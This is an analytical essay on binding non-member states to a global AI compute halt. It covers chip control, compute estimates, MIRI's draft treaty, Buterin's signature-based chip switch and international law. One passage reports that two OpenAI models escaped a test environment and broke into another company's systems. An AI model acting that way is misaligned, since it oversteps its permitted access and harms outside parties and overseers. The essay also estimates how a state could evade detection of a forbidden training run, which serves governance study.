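# Binding non-member states to a global AI compute halt

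## What a compute halt is, and why states outside it matter

A compute halt is an internationally ordered stop to, or deep cut in, the large-scale computing used to train artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters fear that AI will soon advance beyond anyone's ability to control it, and they want to give researchers and governments time to catch up. Nobody has ordered a halt, and there is no halting body, meaning an institution with the power to order, supervise and lift one.

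A halt would restrain the states that agreed to it. A non-member, meaning any state that has not joined the agreement, could keep training and might eventually build the systems the others had given up. Anyone drafting a halt therefore has to decide what the halting body may do to non-members. The answer depends partly on law and partly on physical facts about computing.

### Why chips are the point of control

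An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Leading models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, which are set through training. In training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers. It can be split into pieces that run at the same time, and AI chips are built to run thousands of them at once.

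A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of an AI training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed equal to that of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision (each number is stored in 16 binary digits). The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a four followed by 24 zeros. A single H100 running at half its rated speed would need roughly 250 years to do that, so developers link thousands of chips together.

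The figure for DeepSeek-R1 comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability. Under the draft, states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring.

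Such limits are conceivable because so few companies can make the chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, describes the supply chain. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of them in only a couple of plants. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that can print circuits small enough, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. Chips can't be copied across borders as easily as algorithms and data, so a few governments acting together could decide who gets them.

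China is trying to build its own version of every link in this chain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American export controls at the time, so he had reason to sound confident.

### Where the talks stood in December 2026

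Support for some way to slow AI development grew quickly during 2026, much of it inside the companies that would have to slow down. On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

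Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. But Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported on 7 December that he would back a full pause only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

Governments have moved less, and nothing the United States and China have announced would limit the size of a training run. In September, American and Chinese officials agreed to keep talking about AI safety and suggested a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).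 When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for keeping the technology under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). According to Bessent, they did agree that humans must take part in major military decisions. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

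### What one outsider can do

The danger from a non-member rises steeply with the number of chips it has. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the calculation uses half the rated speed of each H100, or 495 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them together would perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would take about 126 million seconds, or four years, to perform 10^24. The other times in the table are calculated the same way, and the costs are scaled up from the $500,000 that Scher and colleagues give as the 2025 price of sixteen H100s.

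| H100-equivalents | Rough cost of chips, 2025 prices | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP, 16-bit | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 23 days | 12 days |
| 40,000 | $1.25 billion | 14 hours | 7 hours |

The last column is for 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers when they estimate two years for sixteen chips. With or without that assumption, a cluster below their monitoring threshold is too slow to help a cheat much.

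Many governments could afford the $31 million that 1,000 chips would cost. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but say it is unclear whether they could detect one with 1,000. So a state with modest resources might finish a forbidden training run within a month without being detected.

By itself, that might not matter much, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the 10^24 line below the level at which they expect danger from the algorithms of 2025. A run a hundred times larger would take the thousand-chip state more than six years, and the state with 40,000 chips about two months, so for now the main concern is non-members with large clusters. Smaller clusters could become a concern as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level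 of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a thousand chips could match the ability of the hundredfold larger run in about a month. A halt that also stopped research on algorithms would slow this trend among its members, but researchers in non-member states could keep it going.

### How long a partial halt would last

In late 2025, Scher and colleagues also estimated how soon developers outside a halt would catch up if it lacked full coverage. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

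The first figure may have shrunk since then. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described China's open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) as closing the gap. But labs don't release all their models, and one of the two models that escaped OpenAI's test environment was an unreleased research system more capable than the released one. The true American lead is therefore likely to be longer than released models suggest. A follower may also slow down once it has no leader to imitate. Even with those allowances, a US halt that China ignored would probably gain only months.

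Open weights also cast doubt on the second figure, a couple of years, because a developer in a third country can download a model that somebody else has published and train it further, rather than start from its own best model. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and proposed a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, for further training of existing models. A thousand H100-equivalents would reach that limit in a little over two days.

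Before they sign, states will consider what happens if a rival keeps building. Axios described the standard dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this is too gloomy. In his illustration, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your own country rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing looks better if the rival rushes, but if the rival holds back, holding back can be better even without a treaty to compel it, because winning the race is not worth the extra risk.

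Carlsmith's argument helps when two powers are both cautious, but he concedes that a state which does not believe in the danger may rush whatever the others do. One such outsider can put the members back in the bad case. The MIRI Technical Governance Team likewise expects that members may drop the agreement and join the race if they find an outsider racing to build superintelligence and doubt that they can stop it. It also describes slower damage. Researchers could move to a non-member, firms in member states could quietly send forbidden work there, and the non-member's AI companies, free of compliance costs, could undercut everyone else's.

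In a statement that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that the United States, China and the countries those two could sway would be enough to begin a halt. In MIRI's two texts, Scher and colleagues insist that an effective halt must extend to all countries, while the Technical Governance Team holds that partial adoption is workable if the members control the chips. These two positions are compatible only if a halt can reach states that have not signed it, and whether it would be permitted to do so is a separate question.

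### Four kinds of non-member

States stay outside agreements for different reasons, and the reason affects what a halting body can fairly ask of them.

A holdout is a non-member that was offered membership and refused. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, are roughly in this position. A holdout may doubt that the danger is real, or accept that it is but dislike the terms. For example, a state might object that MIRI's draft would begin with a governing council of only the United States and China. A refusal at least gives the members something to negotiate over.

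An excluded state is one that the members did not invite or refused to admit. Taiwan is the most important case for AI because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and most governments do not recognise it as a state. An excluded government can still follow a treaty's rules. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, yet declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

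A state may also join a halt and later leave, as North Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from which it withdrew and built nuclear weapons. Unlike a holdout, such a state may have gained chips, knowledge or the trust of other members while it belonged. The MIRI Technical Governance Team treats leavers as an outsized risk because it expects members to hold most of the world's AI hardware. Its draft would have a departing state spend twelve months helping to neutralise that state's large clusters.

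The last kind of state outside a halt has so little computing power that nobody thought to ask it to join. It is excluded through neglect rather than by decision. It may never have wanted a frontier model, but it may well want hospitals, schools and companies that use AI, and a halt could fix its share of the world's computing power close to zero. Joining may not be a simple remedy, since the costs of monitoring weigh more on a small economy. Such a state also matters to the members' safety, because a thousand chips would fit in one building and an offshore laboratory needs a host. Other powers are already competing for these governments' goodwill. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

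### Legality and legitimacy

A measure against any of these states can fail on legality or, separately, on legitimacy. A measure is legal if international law permits it. A body is legitimate if it has the right to make and enforce its rules, so that those subject to them have reason to comply beyond fear or gain.

Legality and legitimacy do not always coincide. If every state in the chip supply chain refused to sell to one small country, each refusal might be lawful, but the country could still ask why a group it had no part in should set the limit on its computing. Conversely, if a widely trusted halting body disabled a non-member's data centre just before a dangerous run, most of the world might approve of the decision and the body that made it, and the act might still be illegal.

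State consent is the usual starting point for both. The legal reason is that the world has no legislature. Carlsmith observes that no international body plays the role that a national government plays at home. States are equal in law, so none can legislate for another, and most of their obligations to one another begin as promises. A promise binds only the state that makes it, so under the third-state rule a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state without its consent.

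Consent helps give international bodies the legitimacy that national governments get from elections and courts. A halting body would have no voters and would draw most of its authority from the governments that joined. A member that finds a rule inconvenient still has a reason to follow it, because it agreed to. A non-member never agreed, so the halting body would have to offer it a different reason.

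Consent is still an imperfect basis for binding states. A government that signs under threat of sanctions has not fully consented, and some governments do not represent the people they sign for. A compute halt raises a harder problem, because a large training run may endanger people far outside the state that permits it. Those people have not agreed to the risk, so they can object to a holdout's training runs on the same grounds that the holdout objects to rules made without its consent.

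## Listing what a halt would do to a non-member

The members of a halt could refuse to sell chips to a non-member or bomb its data centres. Either might stop a training run, but the non-member would have a far stronger complaint about the bombing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) catalogues the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six of the proposals include satellite surveillance, four include kill switches in chips, and three include export controls on AI chips. The catalogue groups measures by technical purpose and deliberately leaves out law and sovereignty. To judge what a halting body may do, a drafter needs to re-sort them by what each does to a state that never agreed to the halt.

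### Interests and rights

*International Treaties and Third States* (Schweisfurth, 1985) draws the most useful distinction here, between treaties that merely affect the interests of a third state (a state not party to the treaty) and treaties that would alter its rights and duties.

A third state has no legal remedy against a treaty that only harms its interests. The Soviet Union saw the North Atlantic Treaty as a threat, and in 1951 it tried to talk Turkey out of joining. It could protest and bargain, provided it did not use illegal pressure, but it could not challenge the treaty in law. Under the third-state rule, however, a treaty cannot change a third state's rights or duties without its consent, unless a rule from outside the treaty already binds that state.

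Harm to a non-member's interests can still be severe. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1983, members had to limit the coffee they bought from non-members whenever export quotas were in force, so a non-member could lose a large part of its market. Schweisfurth nevertheless regarded the loss as a factual side effect, because the agreement restrained only the members, as buyers, and did not oblige any non-member to export less. A chip embargo has the same structure, except that it restrains members as sellers.

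The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs came closer to imposing obligations on non-members. Its board could ask a non-member for estimates, propose consultations, call on its government to take remedial measures, and report the matter to the members if the government did nothing, but the non-member did not have to comply. A halting body could have similar powers to ask, urge and publicise without the non-member's consent.

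Some Soviet lawyers argued that the states most directly interested in a subject had a right to take part in any treaty about it. Schweisfurth rejected this, partly because a great power can declare itself interested in almost anything. He compared every state's capacity to make treaties to the capacity to marry, which gives no one a claim to a particular spouse. By his reasoning, an excluded state could not insist on joining a halt, however much it lost by being left out.

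He allowed one exception, for treaties that set up a legal regime for a particular territory. For example, nobody can set up such a regime for the Panama Canal without Panama. By the same reasoning, members of a halt may regulate their own sales without asking anyone, but they cannot regulate data centres in a non-member's territory.

### A ladder of eight measures

Schweisfurth classified whole treaties, whereas a halt would combine many measures in one treaty. His distinction also works for single measures if the drafter asks whether members could carry out each one without changing the non-member's legal position. If they could, the measure affects only the non-member's interests. If the measure would be lawful only because the non-member had lost a right or acquired a duty, it affects the non-member's legal position.

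The table lists the measures from mildest to harshest. The last column shows where each appears in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Measure | Interests or rights? | Article in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell | Interests | VI |
| Conditions on goods or services sold | Interests, plus any duty the buyer accepts | VI, for rented chips |
| Remote switch-off | Interests if the buyer knew the chip needed renewal; rights if a member breaks into the machine | VII, for members' chips |
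| Spying | Interests from outside the territory; rights if aircraft, agents or hackers enter it | X |
| Sanctions | Interests if members just stop trading; rights if they freeze state property or break a trade treaty | XII |
| Seizure in transit | Rights, unless the goods are still in a member's territory | XII |
| Cyber sabotage | Rights | XII |
| Armed attack | Rights | XII |

If a measure infringes a non-member's rights, the members need a justification from outside their own treaty. International law permits some infringements, for instance in self-defence.

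Four measures can fall on either side of the line, and remote switch-off is the hardest to place. A manufacturer can make a chip that stops unless someone renews its permission to run, and can tell the buyer so. Withholding the renewal is then much like refusing a further sale. A member might instead hide a switch in the chip, or send a command through the non-member's networks to a machine that the non-member owns outright. That would be much like sabotage, although the chip would stop in the same way. A drafter who wants to avoid anything like sabotage should put the need for renewal in the contract of sale. Whether a state with no other supplier really consents by buying is a question of legitimacy.

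Members will be tempted to escalate because the milder measures mostly affect chips that nobody has sold yet. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Members cannot refuse to sell a chip that has already been sold, and they can switch it off remotely only if it has a built-in switch. Otherwise, they would have to find it and then persuade its owner or use force.

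The order of the rungs does not reliably show how much a non-member would suffer. An embargo, which does not violate the non-member's rights, could hold back its computing for as long as the halt lasted, whereas sabotage of one cooling system, which does violate them, might set it back a month.

### Buterin's switch

One published design relies almost entirely on the switch-off rung. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, described a "soft pause", a way to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. "d/acc" is his name for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without central control. He would rather make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and he offers the pause in case liability proves too weak.

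Manufacturers would fit industrial-scale AI hardware with a secure component that lets it run only if it receives signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A digital signature is a number computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the secret key. Each week the three bodies would in effect sign a statement that chips may run that week, and any chip that received it with all three signatures would keep working.

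The switch is all-or-nothing because the signed statement does not mention any particular chip, owner or country, so signatures that satisfy one chip satisfy every chip. If the three bodies wanted to shut down a single country, they would have to send signatures to everyone else, and any recipient could copy them to that country. Sparing a friendly army during a halt would be just as difficult, because signatures that kept the army's chips running would restart everybody's if they leaked. To prevent secret deliveries, Buterin suggests that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record kept by many independent computers. If each statement listed the serial numbers it covered, the three bodies could license chips individually and use the switch as a sanction.

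A chip needs signatures from all three bodies to run, so any one of them could start a halt by withholding its signature, and the other two could not prevent it. A non-member would have no say in that decision, but its chips would run on the same terms as those in Washington or Beijing.

Buterin argues that targeting only industrial hardware, and accepting a 90–99% cut in compute, would avoid "forcing draconian measures on small countries against their will". He is right that nobody would need to shut down every small cluster, because his plan lets 1–10% of compute remain. He also objects to export controls because they divide the world into trusted and untrusted sides, and his switch does treat all states alike.

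But the 90–99% is a worldwide average, and each country would lose whatever share of its computing ran on fitted chips. If a small country had one data centre of 1,000 chips, all fitted, and a large country had 100,000 chips, 90,000 of them fitted, the switch would cut their combined computing by about 90%. The small country would lose all its chips, while the large one would keep 10,000, enough to pass MIRI's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three days.

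The large country is also more likely to own chips without the component. It may have a bigger old stock, and if it has its own chip factories it can decline to fit the component. A country that imports every chip has no such choice. Buterin's claim is close to backwards for those countries, because the switch is most binding on the governments least able to refuse it. A halt would stop their chips against their will without anyone infringing their rights.

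The switch would take time to become effective. A halt could cut computing by 90% only once fitted chips provided nine times as much of it as unfitted ones, and by 99% only once the ratio reached 99 to one. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips, so a 90% cut would require roughly 180 million new fitted chips of the same power. The true number would be lower, because new chips are faster, old ones wear out, and owners might refit some. Even so, manufacturers would need to start fitting chips long before a halt was needed, and until the ratio was high enough, a halt would depend on other rungs of the ladder.

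Buterin expects inspectors to verify the hardware at random. They would need only the host state's permission to inspect a factory, but they would need the non-member's permission to inspect its data centres. He admits that the scheme is a stopgap, since what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### MIRI's draft, article by article

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers nearly every measure on the ladder. The relevant provisions are spread across several articles, and some have an effect only in combination.

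Article I sets a general rule that only members may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. It excludes non-members "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Read literally, this forbids non-members from using chips they already have. But under the third-state rule, the clause can bind only members, as a promise to withhold supplies.

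Members also promise in Article I to assist "reasonable measures" against dangerous AI development in non-member states, or at least not to impede them. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, signatories need not enforce the ban on non-signatories themselves.

Under a clause in Article II's definitions, members are to assume that any training run exceeding the treaty's limits without authorisation from its technical body is meant to create superintelligence, whatever the developer actually intends. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, so a non-member that repeated that run to build an ordinary chatbot would fall under the presumption. The clause might even cover runs above 10^22 FLOP, because Article IV also forbids those without inspectors' approval. A thousand H100s would exceed that threshold in under six hours.

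Under the embargo in Article VI, sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-members face a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse an export licence unless there is a special reason to grant it. Members may sell non-members advanced chips unrelated to AI only if the technical body authorises and tracks the sale. "Advanced" means made on a 28-nanometre process or better. Manufacturers introduced that process around 2011, and chips at least that advanced are now common in phones and cars. The article does not restrict sales of these non-AI chips between members.

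Non-members could still rent AI chips located in member states, with monitoring to make sure they did not train forbidden models. Koopmanschap and Barten list this draft as the only one of their eight that restricts cloud access for non-members, but the restriction is not in the article. Scher and colleagues mention it in their notes as a further step that members could take, along with cutting non-members off from AI models offered over the internet. A non-member's negotiator would want to know whether the restriction was part of the article or only an option, because rented chips might be all that the country's hospitals and companies had left.

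Article VII of the draft also allows for chips that the treaty's governing council can disable remotely if it cannot verify what they are doing. Unlike Buterin's signatures, this mechanism could single out a particular cluster. It would apply to chips in members' declared data centres, so it would affect a non-member only if that state had kept such chips after leaving the treaty or smuggled them in.

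Article X covers surveillance. Scher and colleagues encourage but do not require members to help one another detect dangerous AI work in non-member countries. Members may use satellites, aircraft, signals interception and cyber operations, in line with generally recognised principles of international law. That condition does not settle how far a member may intrude into a non-member's computers. The council may also request information from non-members, much as the narcotics board could. Members offer asylum to whistleblowers, and the article does not limit the offer to citizens of member states, so a non-member's own engineers would have a reason to report dangerous AI work.

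If milder measures fail, members may take "protective actions" under Article XII. Any member with credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence, or is about to, may act against it, whether or not that state has joined. Except in emergencies, members should begin with sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, they may sabotage computers, seize chips or use military force. A member's actions must be necessary and proportionate, and it must explain them publicly and stop once the threat is gone. It may not use them to take territory or change a government.

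The article justifies all this partly by the right of self-defence, a claim that needs separate testing. The trigger is work aimed at superintelligence "in violation of" the treaty's articles, but a state cannot violate a treaty it never joined. Article II adds to the problem by supplying the dangerous purpose automatically, so evidence of one large training run might be enough to justify an attack even if nobody had shown what the non-member intended. Requiring independent evidence of intent or dangerous ability before anyone used force would remove the worst of this problem, but it would slow the response somewhat.

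Members also agree in Article XII not to treat a measured protective action as aggression or to retaliate for it. The non-member under attack has made no such agreement and keeps whatever right of self-defence it had. But any of its allies that have joined the treaty have promised not to answer such an attack with reprisals or sanctions.

Article XI lets any member, but only members, report the misuse of protective actions. A non-member whose data centre has been destroyed would have to rely on a friendly member to complain on its behalf, or take its case to the Security Council or some other body outside the treaty.

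### Who would decide

The draft exists in two versions, which hardly differ on the points above, except for the remote switch, but differ greatly in who would hold these powers. The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing for a ban on superintelligence. Its drafters warn that they are "not well-versed in international law". Scher and colleagues wrote the later version.

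| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Council decisions | Majority for most matters | Consensus |
| Assembly of all members | Meets yearly, one vote each, sets overall policy | None; a review conference every three years |
| Amendments | No member may object | The council alone decides |
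| Budget | All members pay | Council members pay |
| Training runs above 10^22 FLOP | Members report them; silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |

A non-member has no vote in either version, but the earlier one gives it more protection because more of the participating states might speak for it. The ten elected seats go to different regions of the world, and the five permanent members would need at least three elected members to make a majority of the council. Under the later version, the council can invite other members to join its debates without a vote.

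The difference matters most after an attack. In both versions, the council reviews each protective action and may respond if it finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate. The earlier version lets a majority make that finding and requires the council to report to the assembly of all members. The later version requires consensus and drops the reporting requirement. If the United States or China had carried out the attack, the council could not find against that country without its agreement. A non-member would have good reason to regard such a review as worthless.

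Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that AI changes quickly, that a treaty is easier to adapt when few states must agree, and that the two leading AI powers will dominate any bargain anyway. Speed is a fair concern, but it does not justify giving an attacker a veto over the review of its own attack. Removing that veto would not slow any decision about chips or thresholds. Scher and colleagues leave room for other states to join the council, though MIRI describes it as consisting "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two powers.

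The smaller council also makes membership less attractive. The text in If Anyone Builds It would give a joining state a vote, a chance of a council seat and the power to block amendments. The later text would give it a supply of supervised chips, the right to complain and the right to suggest changes, which the council could ignore. Under the later text, the state would pay nothing towards the budget, but amendments it had opposed could bind it. It could avoid them only by leaving the treaty, and it would then lose its chip-making equipment and its large clusters.

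## Finding a rule that binds without consent

The members of a halt would need a justification from outside their own treaty before seizing a non-member's chips or disabling its data centre. It would help if the non-member already had a legal duty not to do the training run, because the run would then break the law as well as threaten the members. That duty might come from treaty law, custom, the rule against harming other countries, or the United Nations Security Council.

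### What treaty law allows

The third-state rule is Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty on how treaties are made and applied. In *Treaties and Third States*, Rozakis studied its drafting and found nobody who contested the general rule, either at the conference or in the expert commission that prepared the text. Newly independent and socialist states pressed for strict consent, and Western governments resisted little. The United States and India have never joined the Vienna Convention, but Article 34 restates a much older customary rule that protects them too.

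Under Article 35, a treaty can create a duty for a third state if the parties intend that and the third state expressly accepts the duty in writing. Schweisfurth regards this as a separate agreement between the parties and the third state, which does not become a party to the treaty. A government that could not or did not want to join a halt might accept a single duty this way, such as reporting every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents.

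Such a state would have one advantage over a member. Under Article 37, the parties generally cannot change a non-member's duty without its consent, unless the two sides agreed otherwise, whereas under MIRI's later draft the governing council could amend the treaty for all its members. A drafter who wanted changes to the thresholds to bind everyone would have to write that into the non-member's letter of acceptance.

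None of this reaches a holdout, which by definition has refused.

### How a halt could harden into custom

Article 38 also leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule may bind non-member states by becoming customary law, meaning a general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, explained how a treaty rule can become custom and so bind states outside the treaty. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by a method laid down in a 1958 convention that West Germany had signed but not ratified. They argued that the method had become custom. The Court disagreed. It said a treaty rule can become custom even within a short time, but the rule must be general in character, and state practice must be extensive and nearly uniform, including the practice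 of states whose interests the rule specially affects.

Lawyers disagree about whether a customary rule can bind a state that has not recognised it. On what Schweisfurth calls the liberal view, a rule binds every state once most states, including the specially interested ones, recognise it. On the rigid view, which he prefers, it binds only the states that have themselves recognised it. He thinks the liberal view would let states evade Article 34 by relabelling a treaty rule as custom. The Court's approach is closer to the liberal view, and most governments now accept that custom can bind a state that stayed silent.

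A halt would have trouble meeting the Court's conditions. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP relies on a technical threshold that a council can revise, so it is a poor candidate for a general rule. A ban on building superintelligence would be a better one, but states would disagree about which projects it covered. The specially affected states would include those with large clusters or AI companies, so a holdout with many chips could stop the rule from forming just by continuing the banned activity.

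Restraint by members would be weak evidence of a rule that binds non-members, because the members would be obeying a treaty. Restraint by states that cannot afford large clusters would be even weaker evidence. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not find a general belief that the law forbade their use, even though no state had used one for half a century. Some states had refrained while reserving the right to use them.

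Even if a customary rule did form, a state could escape it by opposing it clearly and consistently from the time it was forming (a "persistent objector"). In 1951, the International Court of Justice decided that a supposed ten-mile limit on closing off bays could not bind Norway, which had always opposed applying it to the Norwegian coast. Scholars disagree about how often this exception has decided a case. States cannot use it against the few rules from which no state may depart, such as the ban on genocide, but a ban on large training runs is nowhere near that status.

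A government can object with little more than a series of letters and speeches. A holdout would have strong reason to object, so customary law would mostly bind states that had not been following the issue, which are likely to be the ones with the fewest chips.

### Treaties that are said to bind everyone

Some lawyers believe that certain treaties bind all states from the start, because they settle the status of a place or serve an interest that everyone shares. The Antarctic Treaty is the usual example. Twelve states signed it in 1959, banning military bases, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste on the continent. They also promised to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, to see that nobody acted there against the treaty's principles. Non-members have largely gone along with this, although Malaysia began attacking the arrangement at the United Nations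 as an exclusive club in 1983 and continued for years before joining the treaty in 2011.

That promise commits the parties to make efforts of their own and does not require outsiders to do anything. Schweisfurth reports that most members of the commission that drafted the Vienna Convention refused to treat such "objective regimes" as a special kind of treaty. The scholar Philippe Cahier found only two cases of the idea in practice, one about the Åland Islands and one about Namibia, and thought neither persuasive. Schweisfurth also cites a study by Eckart Klein, who found that no such treaty binds everyone by itself. Klein explained most cases by custom, or by the outsiders' own recognition or acquiescence. For the rest, he argued that outsiders had given the treaty's parties the power to settle the matter, which Schweisfurth counted as another form of consent.

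A halt would be a harder case than Antarctica because every data centre on land stands in some government's territory, while no state's claim to Antarctic territory is generally accepted.

Some Soviet lawyers went further, arguing that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests bound outsiders because the treaties mattered so much to world peace and outsiders could otherwise defeat their purpose. Supporters of a halt might well say the same. Schweisfurth agreed with both points as policy but denied that either creates a legal duty. If a treaty would fail without universal obedience, its members have a good reason to recruit outsiders, but they cannot bind those who refuse by declaring the treaty universal.

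### The duty not to harm other countries

A more promising rule began with a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. They let the smelter keep running but limited its emissions and required instruments to measure the smoke.

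The International Court of Justice stated the principle more broadly in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged two British warships. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Its later cases developed this duty mainly for environmental harm.

The Court applied this duty to climate change in an advisory opinion of July 2025. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and other courts give them great weight. The Court held that the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate applies equally to states inside and outside the climate treaties. A non-member that cooperates in a way equivalent to a member may, in certain instances, be considered to meet the duty, while one that does not cooperate has "the full burden" of showing that its policies comply.

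Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, points out that customary international law continues to bind the United States, one of the largest emitters, after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. By analogy, a state that refused to join a compute halt, or left one, might still have to explain how it was protecting everyone else.

The analogy depends first on whether the duty covers AI. The Court has developed the duty most fully for environmental harm, and an AI system that escaped control might kill people without damaging the environment in any ordinary sense. The 1949 principle is wide enough to cover such a case, but no international court has applied either version of the duty to AI training.

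The next obstacle would be disagreement about how dangerous AI is, though the law has come to require less proof of danger since Trail. The arbitrators in that case wanted proof of injury. The Court now asks whether there is a risk of significant harm, judging probability and severity together and including harm that may come only in the long term. A small probability could therefore be enough if the harm were severe. If a training run had one chance in a thousand of killing everyone, the expected toll would be about eight million deaths.

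A government also cannot wait for certainty. According to the Court, a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Many governments would find it hard to say that there are no such indications for AI, because 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

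But the Court said that the duty becomes more demanding where generally recognised science shows that serious harm is highly probable. On climate change, it could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. Governments have not endorsed any comparable findings about superintelligence, and a state that refused to join the halt could cite respected scientists who think the danger is remote. A court would probably find that the duty applied but hesitate to interpret it strictly.

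The duty also concerns effort rather than results. In the climate opinion, the Court expected a state to regulate private operators, enforce its rules, seek out the relevant science, assess dangerous projects in advance, and sometimes notify and consult other states. A state need not sign any treaty, but it must make good-faith attempts at collective action. How much it must do depends on its capacity, so a poor country that hosted a foreign laboratory might owe less than a rich one.

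*The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* (Mayer 2026) argues that the opinion leaves the content of the duty unclear. Judge Georg Nolte denied that fixed emission limits could be derived from a state's general customary duty alone. By the same reasoning, a halting body could not derive a limit of 10^24 FLOP from such a duty alone. Mayer suggests that courts could instead look for signs that a state is really trying, and presume that it is not if it repeatedly fails to take the expected steps. The state could then rebut the presumption.

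For AI, those signs might include a licensing law, an independent risk assessment before each large run, incident reports to other governments, and a willingness to talk to the halting body. A holdout that let a company train a huge model in secret would show few of them. It would be much harder to fault a state that licensed the company, published the assessment and consulted its neighbours, even if it then allowed a run ten times over the members' limit. The duty could require such a state to stop only if the evidence showed that no lesser precaution would be adequate.

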